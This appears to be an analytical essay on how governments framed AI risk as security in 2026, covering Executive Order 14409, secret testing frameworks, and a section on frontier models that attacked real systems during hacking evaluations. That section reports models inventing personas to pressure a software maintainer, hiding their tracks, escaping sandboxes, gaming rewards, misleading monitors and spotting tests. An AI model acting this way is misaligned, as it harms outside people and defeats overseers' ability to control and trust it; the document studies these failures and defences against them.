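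### The courts as an audience

Federal agencies were the first audience that mattered. On 27 February the General Services Administration, which buys technology for the government, suspended access to Anthropic's models, and the government's personnel office blocked Claude. The Treasury and other agencies followed within days. Many agencies acted on the president's social media post before Hegseth made a formal determination. In the terms of Balzacq, Léonard and Ruzicka, agencies and contractors were the enabling audience, and the courts could only confirm or undo what those groups had already accepted.

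The D.C. Circuit accepted much of the security argument from the start. In April, according to the Clearinghouse's case summary, it weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage the military's access to AI "during an active military conflict". Lin wrote that the "empty invocation of national security is not a blank check" to punish critics.

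Courts are an unusual audience because a judge can uphold an official's power to identify threats without sharing the official's fear. Roe distinguishes moral support from a formal mandate. The department has a formal mandate from one court under one statute, and the full D.C. Circuit could still withdraw it.

The government's conduct weakened its claim to moral support. In April 2026, while government lawyers were defending the designation, senior White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on its new Mythos model, and news outlets reported that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun to deploy the model.

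## Executive Order 14409 and classified testing

Anthropic's Mythos model, which the NSA began deploying during the Pentagon's dispute with the company, also helped change the White House's position on testing AI. On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up classified tests of how well frontier models can hack and invited developers to give the government early access to the strongest ones. Officials finished the rules for early access two months later and have refused to publish them.

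### How the order came about

Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) says Trump spent his first year back in office systematically dismantling Biden's safety efforts. By spring 2026, however, models could find and exploit large numbers of software flaws. Claims Journal's *Google, Microsoft to Give US Agency Early Access to AI Models* (2026) reported that Mythos had rattled American officials. On 13 May, members of the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) warned National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross that existing procedures could not handle so many discovered flaws. They asked for a plan to handle the reports and for controlled access to the models for "trusted defenders". The order, issued three weeks later, included versions of both.

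A model that finds software flaws helps whoever uses it first. Defenders have to find a flaw, fix it and install the patch on every affected computer, while an attacker needs only one unpatched computer. Giving hospitals and banks access to a model before the public gets it is a reasonable way to protect them, and much of the order is based on this idea.

The White House was already considering government reviews of new models in early May. Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026) noted that the revoked Biden order had contained many of the same ideas, such as having companies submit the results of their own safety tests before release. The leading developers cooperated because they wanted to get defensive tools to defenders sooner and, according to Axios, because they hoped to avoid "more draconian steps".

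Trump was ready to sign a version of the order in late May. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that the White House cancelled the ceremony after an overnight campaign by technology figures including Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser. *New AI Executive Order*, by the lawyers Cooper, Cease and colleagues (2026), says executives had already gathered at the White House. Sacks reportedly dismissed the draft as "just something doomers wanted", meaning people who expect AI to end in catastrophe. Trump said he did not want a "blocker" in the way of America's lead over China. The draft was meant to protect American computers from hackers, so he was setting one security argument against another.

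Although the ceremony was cancelled, the objections changed little of the text. *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (Pompilio, 2026) describes the signed order as nearly identical to a draft that Politico published on 22 May. The clearest concession cut the government's early access from up to 90 days to up to 30. The clause ruling out a licensing system was already in the May draft, although some officials had publicly compared their plan to the Food and Drug Administration's approval of medicines. Sacks's complaint was mistaken, since the order mentions none of the dangers that "doomers" are known for worrying about.

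### What the order measures

The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), puts the Treasury, the NSA and CISA in charge of the testing system. They must develop a classified process for measuring the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models and set the threshold at which a model becomes a *covered frontier model*. The NSA's director decides whether a model meets that threshold after consulting other officials, including Cairncross and the president's science adviser. The officials listed for this consultation include no one from the Commerce Department, whose institute has tested frontier models since 2024. NIST's director is only consulted on the design of the wider system.

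Biden had already assigned classified cyber tests to the NSA. Trump added the power to decide which models need special treatment, and asked the agencies to design a framework through which developers could take three steps:

1. **Ask.** A developer finds out from the government whether a model still under development counts as a covered frontier model.
2. **Give access.** If it does, the developer lets the government use the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners".
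3. **Choose partners.** The developer and the government select the organizations that will get the model early, so that they can strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure.

In the second step, the 30 days' access is counted back from the model's release to trusted partners, although press reports often describe it as access before *public* release. The order sets no limit on how long trusted partners may have the model before everyone else, so it could stay with a small group for months without exceeding the 30 days.

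The order bases coverage on cyber capability alone. If *c* is a model's result on the classified tests and *t* is the threshold, the model is covered when

*c* ≥ *t*

The threshold is classified too, and the agencies share their assessments with developers and researchers only "as appropriate". A developer may therefore not know whether its next model will qualify.

Set beside two earlier American documents, the order covers a narrower range of dangers:

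| Danger named as something to test for | Biden's memorandum, October 2024 | Lutnick's tasks, June 2025 | Order 14409, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Biological and chemical weapons | Yes | Yes | No |
| Malicious acts that a model carries out autonomously | Yes | No | No |
| Automated development of other dangerous models | Yes | No | No |

The difference is partly due to the order's focus on cyber defence. Elsewhere in the government, the institute at Commerce still has instructions to test for biological and chemical weapons. But under the order, a model that could guide someone through making a pathogen would not qualify as a covered frontier model if it was no better at hacking than last year's models, and the NSA would have no reason under the order to request early access to it.

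The order does not mention misalignment or loss of control. It does use the phrase "insider-risk", but in reference to protecting the companies' models while the government has access to them. A cyber test gives some idea of how hard a model would be to contain, but in the British institute's terms it measures capability, not propensity. Two equally skilled models would get the same score even if one hacks only when a user tells it to and the other also hacks when that would help it finish an unrelated task.

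The order's section on crime has a similar gap. Trump told the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting anyone who uses AI, including AI agents, to break into computers. This suits cases where a criminal uses AI as a tool much better than cases where a model breaks into a company without instructions, as several models did during tests that summer.

The NSA knows about this kind of danger, since it helped write the October guidance on agents that breach their operators' controls. But that guidance is advice to companies and does not affect which models are covered.

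### How voluntary is it?

The order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". According to Lennett, Senator Bernie Sanders complained that the order was voluntary and did "almost nothing to protect Americans". By contrast, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called the order a "significant win for the military-industrial complex" and said its voluntarism was a fiction. He feared that officials would use such an open-ended order to influence other parts of AI development, including what models may say.

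An analysis on the legal website Mondaq explains how a voluntary programme can become nearly compulsory, because a company that stays out risks reputational damage and more national-security scrutiny. Events in June made such scrutiny easy to imagine.

On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security sent Anthropic a directive under its export-control powers. Protect Democracy, a non-profit group, later sued for the government's records, and its *Complaint* (2026) alleges that the company had 90 minutes to comply. Public access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 stopped worldwide. Access to Mythos 5 returned first for "trusted partners" that government agencies had designated, and on 30 June the bureau lifted its controls on both models. The complaint also alleges that nobody had used this legal authority before to control access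 to an AI model.

These allegations come from one side, but their outline matches press accounts. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the government effectively took the two models off the market and then worked with Anthropic to strengthen security. Officials also worked closely with OpenAI before it released GPT-5.6 on 9 July, and Google gave the government early access to its 3.5 Flash Cyber model. Protect Democracy alleges that OpenAI privately agreed in late June to limit its newest models to government-vetted partners.

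The clause against licensing did not prevent any of this. It limits only what the order's section on frontier models authorizes, so officials could still use export controls or other existing laws. A developer deciding in July whether to volunteer its next model for testing knew what had happened to Anthropic the month before.

### The unpublished framework

On Monday 3 August a White House official said the administration had completed the framework by its deadline. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. The order classifies the benchmarking process but not the framework, so observers had expected to see at least some of its details. The official replied that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

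White House staff went through the framework the next day with Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller firms, according to Forlini. Forlini's sources called the document a "current draft", although the White House had described it as complete. The AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, also lists Google among those with access to the details. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that companies without an invitation had not been told the details, and that it was unclear whether any allied government could become a trusted partner.

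Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a foreign-policy think tank, called the decision "baffling" and objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. In September, more than two dozen organizations from the left and the right signed a letter asking the White House to publish the framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology organized the letter, which Semafor first reported.

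### The records lawsuit

In August the Protect Democracy Project requested records under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone ask for federal documents, subject to certain exemptions. It asked for the framework's text, the terms for taking part, the names of the participants, the criteria for choosing trusted partners and the legal basis for the programme, but not for the classified benchmarks or the threshold. On 1 September it sued the Office of the National Cyber Director and three other agencies.

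Protect Democracy also wanted records about GOLD EAGLE, the clearinghouse that Trump's order had created to collect reports of software flaws, check them and decide which to repair first. The White House launched it on 14 July without naming the companies involved. Its information sharing appears to depend on a 2015 law that protects companies from liability when they share details of cyber threats. That protection was due to expire on 30 September unless Congress extended it. An administration official had acknowledged that without the protection "this effort is fundamentally challenged". Protect Democracy argued that Congress should know how the clearinghouse worked before voting on an extension.

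The government initially released some material. In *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, Marcus (2026) reported receiving 132 pages from Protect Democracy in mid-September but said the framework had been revealed only "very partly". Protect Democracy then narrowed its request. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration declined to produce key documents despite an agreement reached that month.

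The refusal came in a letter of 30 October. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the accompanying index, which lists 30 records with a total of 60 pages, all withheld in full:

- **The framework.** It is seven pages long, bears the date 31 July and has the title "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models".
- **A draft executive order.** This also has seven pages and is dated 24 May. The government cites it as the record that covers the programme's legal authority.
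- **Messages to AI companies.** The remaining 28 records, dated from 25 June to 17 September, identify trusted partners that could use a covered model before its release.

The government wrote that disclosure "reasonably could be expected to cause grave damage to national security". It also relied on exemptions for confidential business information and internal advice. The national-security exemption applies to properly classified information, which is hard to reconcile with the official's remark in August. Officials may have classified the framework later, or the remark may have been careless.

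In the index, the first message about trusted partners is dated more than a month before the framework, so officials were choosing who could use a powerful model before they had finished the selection rules. According to the letter, the partners come from confidential customer lists submitted to the government, so an organization that was not already a customer of a leading developer may have had little chance of selection.

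Withholding the legal analysis matters more if the programme is voluntary only in name. The government needs little legal authority to ask a company to cooperate, but much more to decide which models may be sold and who may buy them. Protect Democracy alleges that the government is making those decisions. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether this is true without the documents. As of early November, Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the government's reasons for refusing to release them.

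### American testers first

Britain's institute relies on companies to share unreleased models voluntarily, which leaves it exposed to pressure from Washington. On 24 September Politico reported that the Trump administration had told OpenAI and Anthropic not to give the institute their newest models. Other outlets repeated the story in different terms. The headline of *СМИ* (2026), from the Russian state news agency RIA Novosti, called the step a ban, while *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), a Reuters report carried by Deccan Chronicle, called it a request.

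According to Deccan Chronicle, the White House wanted to make sure American systems were secure before companies shared the models with partners. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) gives a blunter reason: "Because they're American companies". Both reasons fit the order, which lets the US government use a covered model before any other trusted partner. The first concerns the danger while defenders repair their systems. The second treats the models as national property and would apply even if every American system were already secure.

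On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed the request, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). American developers could again give the British institute early access without getting into trouble with their own government.

If the request had remained in force, the harm would have gone beyond diplomacy. The British institute tests whether models deceive their operators or hide their abilities, while the American order requires only cyber tests. Delaying the British tests until after release would have prevented a government body from checking models for misalignment at the stage when its findings could do the most good.

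### How much secrecy does testing need?

According to TechRadar, the White House has argued that parts of the evaluation need to stay secret. The argument is persuasive for the test results, which could help criminals as well as defenders. Developers who knew the exact threshold could also adjust a model to score just below it. Even the list of trusted partners is sensitive, because a foreign intelligence service could learn from it who has a powerful model before everyone else's defences are ready.

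These arguments carry less weight for a seven-page document about procedure. An attacker would not learn how to break into a bank from a public rule that developers should submit certain models, protect them in a certain way and wait up to 30 days. If the framework refers to classified methods, officials could black out those passages. In their letter, they instead maintain that no part of any record can be separated and released.

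Secrecy also removes outside checks on the testers. Protect Democracy notes that independent researchers cannot find out whether the government tests for the kind of failure that led OpenAI's models to attack another company in July. The libertarian Cato Institute (2026) objected to a "hidden, black-boxed" framework whose reasoning the public would never see. If the NSA sets the threshold badly, or if officials favour a company for political reasons, nobody outside the process is well placed to notice. The halt to the US institute's model reports removed another check. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* describes the halt as a pause while agencies carried out the order.

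Another objection is that secrecy favours the companies already involved. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, notes that smaller and open-source developers were largely left out of the August preview. The leading developers can design their next models with the rules in mind, while a newcomer may learn of a requirement only shortly before launch. Developers that publish their weights have a special problem because they cannot limit a model to trusted partners once anyone can download it.

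This advantage exists whether or not officials intended it. They naturally consulted the companies whose models worried them most, and those companies are also the market leaders. Publishing the procedure, and showing the scores and partner lists in confidence to congressional committees or independent auditors, would reduce the problem without helping attackers much.

### A securitizing move, or more?

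Trump's order presents advanced AI as a source of "new national security considerations" and names computer systems and American inventions as the things to protect. This language is milder than the talk of survival in the Copenhagen School's account. The audience was also small. Congress did not vote on the order, and the people whose agreement mattered most in May were Trump and a few technology executives. After he signed it, the AI companies became the enabling audience, because the framework could work only if they took part.

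Most of what the companies agreed to was fairly ordinary. OpenAI and Anthropic had been sharing unreleased models with the US institute since 2024, and by May 2026 the institute had completed more than 40 evaluations, according to Claims Journal. The government could have set up a voluntary testing programme without claiming a grave threat. If the order had stood alone, it would be best described as a securitizing move that led to modest measures.

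The June directive depended on the threat in a way that voluntary testing did not, because export controls give officials power over a product based on what it might do for foreign states or to national security. If Protect Democracy's account is right, officials used those controls for a new purpose and cut off two widely available products with 90 minutes' notice. That would meet Dück and Lucke's test for an extraordinary measure, even though it lasted only 18 days and officials may have had good reasons for it.

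Part of the emergency arrangement seems to have continued after the emergency ended. The earliest message about trusted partners was sent on 25 June, when Anthropic's models were still under export controls, and the latest in mid-September, long after the bureau had lifted the controls. By then, choosing who may use a powerful model had become routine office work, done by email under rules the public has not seen.

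## The 2026 incidents in which models attacked real systems

During tests of hacking ability in the summer of 2026, several frontier models attacked real people and organizations that nobody had told them to attack. The cyber tests under Executive Order 14409 measure whether a model can carry out such attacks, but not why it would. Security specialists tend to explain such incidents by looking for an open connection or a missing alarm, while alignment researchers look for a fault in how the model makes decisions. The UK institute published both kinds of explanation for one incident.

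### A test that reached real people

The AI Security Institute (AISI) measures hacking ability by giving AI agents a simulated network to break into. In July 2026 it ran such an exercise 122 times with seven models. It switched off the developers' filters against hacking to see the full extent of what the models could do, and left internet access on so that the agents could download tools. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, published on 4 August, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet in ten of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

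In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a publicly used software project. It invented several people and used them to press the project's human maintainer to accept the code. When someone publicly challenged the code, the model edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The attempt failed because a human reviewer rejected the code. The institute found no resulting harm, but admitted that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, and that this depended more on alert people than on technical barriers.

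The rate of ten runs out of 122 is a poor guide to how often this would happen. The runs influenced one another, because later agents found and used accounts and instructions that one agent had left, and a single agent took most of the actions during a long effort.

### Two reports on the same events

On 23 October the institute published a second report, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), which again examined the attack on the maintainer.

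| | Security incident report (August) | Alignment investigation (October) |
|---|---|---|
| Question | What did the agents do, whom did they affect, and how can testers prevent a repeat? | Why did Mythos 5 treat a real person as part of the exercise, and do other models do the same? |
| Causes | A persistent agent, a hard and sometimes faulty task, open internet access, no live monitoring, no explicit ban on targeting outsiders | Reasoning biased towards finishing the task; alignment training that may work less well on long tasks than on direct questions |
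| Remedies | Narrower internet access, live monitoring, checks that each task has a legitimate solution | Treating bad behaviour as evidence even if the model says it is in a simulation; research into how training produces such reasoning |

The August report acknowledged the model's role. It described the deception as a by-product of pursuing the task, and noted that faulty instructions could not fully explain it, because in some runs the agent misbehaved even when it had what it needed. Still, the changes the institute promised all concerned the test, because it reasoned that good containment should not depend on how a model behaves.

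Others blamed the testers. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) wrote that the AI Security Institute had "accidentally attacked other companies", which treats the model as a tool. This view has some merit. On 21 July, four days before the attacks began, the institute had reported cheating in all of its cyber evaluations, and it later conceded that it had been too slow to reconsider open internet access as models improved.

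### Comparing what the model said with what it did

During the attack, Mythos 5 had called its targets "personas", meaning characters in the exercise. Järviniemi and colleagues designed an experiment to test whether the model had simply been misinformed, in which case better instructions might have prevented the attack.

A long task produces more text than a model can handle at once, so software periodically replaces the record with a summary. The investigators took a summary from just before the attack and removed misleading words such as "persona". They then added as many as 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test. With each version of the summary, they let the model resume its task while a simulator supplied the outside world's responses, and they separately asked it about the maintainer and the limits of the exercise.

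After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. With all 16 additions, it still continued attacking in all 25 trials. When the investigators then added a section telling it not to attack, it still did in three of 25 trials. Their broad definition of attacking includes preparations, but a lack of information cannot explain these results.

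The model also gave poor reasons for thinking the maintainer was simulated. The most common was that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, though many human developers keep such files. Another was that the clock showed the year 2026, which was correct. Järviniemi and colleagues identified 15 kinds of invalid argument, all of which supported the conclusion that let the attack go ahead. They call this "motivated reasoning" and think the likely motive was to complete the task.

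Five of the six other models in the main comparison also often attacked in cases where they said a real person would be harmed. For three of those five, the gap nearly disappeared when they were asked only whether the maintainer was real, so the size of the effect depends on the wording of the question.

The institute then ran eight models through 100 simulated hacking exercises and recorded how often they tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider:

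| Model | Attempted delivery | Main reason given when it did not proceed |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |

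GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 have the same score, but GPT-5.5 held back mostly because it expected the attack to be difficult. A more skilled model with the same inclinations might go further. Looking only at whether an attack happened would miss this difference, which is probably the best argument for studying a model's reasoning after a security incident.

The newer Anthropic models' low scores are harder to interpret because those models often raised the possibility that they were in an alignment test, whereas Mythos 5 did so in only 2 percent of runs. The newer models may be better behaved or better at recognizing tests. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89 percent of runs that the results it received were fabricated, so its score may not predict what it would do on the real internet.

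### Anthropic changes its explanation

On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a sealed test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Anthropic then searched 141,006 of its own test runs and found three cases in which a Claude model had entered real organizations' systems. An outside firm, Irregular, had built the test environments. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration let them reach the internet.

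Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) judged these cases closer to an "operational failure" than to an alignment failure. The company thought the models had, "arguably reasonably", mistaken real systems for part of the simulation. It was also encouraged that the newest of the three models stopped on its own when it realized its target was real.

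In September Anthropic withdrew much of this. It wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed from what Claude said it believed. It confirmed two kinds of misalignment that it had provisionally identified on 31 August, biased reasoning and recklessness, and added a fourth incident, from January 2026, that its first search had missed. The four cases differed:

- **Mythos 5** published a malicious package in a public software library. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database.
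- **Opus 4.7** attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target. It recognized that the company was real but assumed that the exercise included it.
- **An internal research model** broke into unrelated systems and then stopped. When Anthropic replayed the situation, the model usually carried on, so the good outcome may have been luck.
- **An early version of Opus 4.6** broke into outside systems after it had been unable to abort its task. Anthropic has studied this case less closely.

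Anthropic tested Mythos 5's judgement by showing separate copies of the model each piece of evidence from the incident by itself. The copies took 79 percent of the pieces as signs of a real system, whereas the model had clearly done so about 1 percent of the time during the incident. A reminder to stay within the task's limits stopped the model in 90 percent of replays when it came immediately before the next action, but in only 40 percent when it came three turns earlier. It seems the model could recognize the problem but lost track of it as it worked.

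Anthropic found no sign of concealment, coordination between agents or any goal beyond the assigned task. That finding does not cover the British incident, in which an agent covered its tracks and others shared resources. Anthropic is judging its own product, but its revised account is more believable because it is less flattering than the first. METR has agreed to investigate independently.

Meta and Google also confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests. Järviniemi and colleagues cite Meta's August notice about a third-party test of its Muse Spark 1.1 model and a September report that a Google model had gained access to three outside systems. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) describes another OpenAI case, in which models broke into a real website with the same name as a fictional company.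 The number of cases makes it unlikely that the cause is a flaw peculiar to one developer. But the cases are not fully independent, since Irregular also ran that OpenAI test.

### Models as insider threats

Security specialists already had a category for trusted insiders who do harm. In November 2025, Microsoft's *Beware of double agents* had used it to warn that some AI agents in a workplace might become "double agents", though it also recommended treating AI as a teammate.

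On 10 October 2026, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, proposed in *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era* (Nadella, 2026) that companies treat every frontier model as they would a powerful employee with access to important systems. Such an employee can do harm without malice, by making a mistake or falling under someone else's control. Companies would limit what the model may access, record what it does and keep the controls outside the model, where it cannot alter them. Constantin (2026), in *Nadella wants an emergency brake for AI models that may be compromised*, quotes the advice to "trust the model the least" and counts seven rules, including one on stopping a model in the middle of a task.

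Nadella also wants models to show their reasoning, but accepts that nobody can yet make that reasoning consistently faithful. He introduces the scheme with "Setting aside the hard problem of alignment". Microsoft sells cloud services and security software to the companies that would need these controls, but the advice is sensible regardless.

Security organizations were also taking up the subject. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, distinguishes a model's ordinary errors from more strategic conduct. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* proposes addressing loss of control through staged release, live monitoring, incident handling and repeated authorization. One reason is that in about 29 percent of transcripts from its main behavioural tests, Mythos Preview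 privately considered whether it was being tested.

### OpenAI's pause

On 18 August OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and is rewarded for success. It also began rewriting its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment", according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Anthropic replied that its guardrails prevented the behaviour that might require such a pause. But it had suspended its external cyber tests and some of its riskier training that summer, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

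OpenAI's safety monitoring requires 20 percent extra computing during development, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, cautioned that a model's reasoning does not always accurately reflect its motives, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*.

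In a second pause, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. OpenAI describes its changes since then in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026). Frontier training now runs without live internet access, and the company's strongest models continually test the containment. A central system can cut off a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. OpenAI requires a review before a model moves from research to staff use, and another before release. It has also introduced safety cases, which are written, evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe enough.

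Most of these measures would suit a laboratory handling a dangerous substance. Evidence about a model's aims is most likely to appear in the safety cases, and their value will depend on how good that evidence is.

### Containing a model or changing it

Describing AI risk in security language leads to practical action. Anthropic had described biased reasoning and recklessness in earlier documents about its models, but after the break-ins it paused tests, built monitors that block actions in real time and searched about 481 million transcripts. Security teams also have practices that alignment research lacked, such as notifying victims and publishing an incident report within days. Their measures also work without a theory of the model's motives. Anthropic believes its incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been properly sealed.

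Concern about alignment had already led Anthropic to slow down before the summer, even without a break-in. In February it discarded three days of training after Mythos Preview learned to game its rewards, and in April it froze changes to its training environments for about a month.

One objection to the security approach is that containment and monitoring, as Anthropic itself wrote in August, "don't address why the model took such actions in the first place". The comparison with an employee obscures the developer's ability to shape a model's behaviour through training. An employer cannot remake a careless recruit's character and has to rely on locks and supervision. Dismissing the recruit also removes the danger, but removing one copy of a model does not, because every other copy has the same fault. As far as anyone can tell, these models were trying too hard to do their jobs, rather than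 being disloyal as the term "double agent" suggests.

Layers of protection can also fail together. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) examines this problem for alignment techniques. Suppose two protections each fail 10 percent of the time. If the failures are independent, both fail in 1 percent of cases, but if the same circumstances defeat both, the figure stays at 10 percent. Anthropic found a real example when it tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning after the event. They would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's argument that everything was simulated misled them too. Anthropic's live monitors did catch such behaviour reliably.

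Changing the model would be better than containing it, if developers knew how. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 flawed environments that let it earn rewards by cheating. In simulations, this model broke out of its sandbox and attacked other systems, while the version without that training misbehaved less. This is good evidence that training can produce this behavior. But when Anthropic investigated Mythos 5's biased reasoning, it found no single cause, and the bias did not increase during training. The institute also suspects training but lacked the information to check. For now, much of the protection has to come from containment, and setting alignment aside is reasonable advice for a company that buys a model, though much less so for the company that trains it.

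### Did security framing push misalignment aside?

The UK institute, which ministers had renamed for security, produced one of the most detailed public studies of misaligned behaviour in a real incident, after its own security staff raised the first alarm. The August report had already promised an analysis from both points of view. It also said that harm may come from capable agents exceeding their authority as well as from people misusing models. Ministers had listed only human perpetrators in February 2025. The institute's November letter to the prime minister was mainly about control.

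Anthropic's July account partly supports the opposite worry. For about a month, the company mainly blamed a misconfigured test in its published explanation, and readers had little reason to look further. Haste and self-interest may explain that mistake just as well as security language does, and the company corrected it without changing its vocabulary.

The incidents cannot show how an institute still named for safety would have responded. They also cannot show how models behave in ordinary use, because the testers had asked the models to hack and had removed the usual filters. The incidents left traces that investigators could find. Unusual network traffic alerted the UK institute, and Anthropic searched its test records for signs of internet access. A model that quietly distorted the results of safety research might leave nothing so obvious, so investigators who wait for a security incident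 would probably never look into it. The UK institute was already testing in April 2026 whether models would sabotage safety research.

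## How the EU, China and international bodies name AI risk

Britain and the United States dropped "safety" from the names of their AI institutes, but few other governments have followed. Canada, Singapore and Australia still have AI safety institutes. EU officials use "safety" and "security" together, and Chinese officials use one word for both. When international bodies dropped "safety" in 2025 and 2026, they mostly replaced it with words that have little to do with security, such as "action" or "measurement".

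### Summits without "safety"

The British government called its meeting at Bletchley Park in November 2023 the AI Safety Summit. In February 2025, French President Emmanuel Macron and Indian Prime Minister Narendra Modi hosted the AI Action Summit in Paris. According to the University of Arizona's *Vice President Vance Attends AI Action Summit* (2025), the summit's main themes were innovation, investment, environmental sustainability and access to AI for everyone.

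US Vice President JD Vance went further on 11 February. The Spectator's *JD Vance’s full speech on AI and the EU* quotes him as telling the summit that he had come to talk about "AI opportunity" and that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the future. Grabien's *VP Vance at the AI Action Summit in Paris* reproduces a passage in which he accused authoritarian regimes of stealing AI to strengthen their armed forces and surveillance, and promised to block them. Vance thus dropped safety but kept security against rivals, a framing that excludes models that misbehave without a foreign government's involvement. Lutnick treated safety and security in much the same way that June.

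Vance refused to sign the summit's final statement (Deseret News, 2025). Britain did not sign either, partly because its government thought the statement did too little about national security. Three days after Vance's speech, Kyle announced that Britain was renaming its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Richards (2025), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, cited the renaming as evidence that other countries also wanted to move beyond safety. This equates a turn towards security with a turn towards business opportunity, although the institute continued to test models for dangerous abilities.

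India called its February 2026 meeting the AI Impact Summit. A revised draft of the summit's declaration, Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), has a section headed "Secure and Trusted AI" and does not contain the word "safety". The final version kept the draft's main sentence on "secure, trustworthy and robust AI", according to Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026). Two international organizations and 86 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed it.

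In the New Delhi declaration, "security" means a quality of a well-made product. The diplomats used the word but named no enemy and proposed no emergency measures, so under securitization theory they made no securitizing move. The vagueness probably helped the United States and China endorse the same text. Their rivalry showed on the sidelines, where India joined Pax Silica, an American-led alliance that Fortune (2026) described as an effort to secure chip supply chains and counter Chinese AI.

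### The network of institutes

Ten members, including the EU, Japan and Kenya, founded the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in November 2024. After a meeting in San Diego in early December 2025, they renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The British institute issued a statement on 8 December, according to MLex's *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without 'safety'* (2025). In a press release the next day, *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, the British government attributed the "re-focus" to the network's long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. Britain became the network's coordinator.

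The network's new name contains neither "safety" nor "security" and suits members who want different things from testing. Narayan, the British AI minister, said the network's mission was to build trust. In NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), the American institute said it took part to promote innovation, "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence".

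The members did not rename themselves to match. When they met in Seoul in July 2026, Singapore and Canada still had a "Safety Institute", while France had an institute for "Evaluation and Security", according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). They had also completed their first joint guidance for outside evaluators, on topics such as choosing benchmarks and making results comparable.

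### The EU's code of practice

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the binding AI Act. It has chapters on transparency and copyright, and a third called "Safety and Security". The third applies only to the most capable models, which the act treats as posing "systemic risk".

Developers that sign this chapter must always assess four systemic risks:

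1. **Weapons.** A model could help people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.
2. **Loss of control.** People could become unable to direct, modify or shut down a model reliably. The drafters list misalignment, deception and self-replication among the possible sources.
3. **Cyber offence.** A model could make sophisticated cyberattacks easier.
4. **Harmful manipulation.** A model could help someone to change the beliefs or behaviour of large numbers of people.

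Only the third of these dangers determines which models Executive Order 14409 covers. The EU's list of four systemic risks omits discrimination, although developers must also consider risks to fundamental rights when they look for others.

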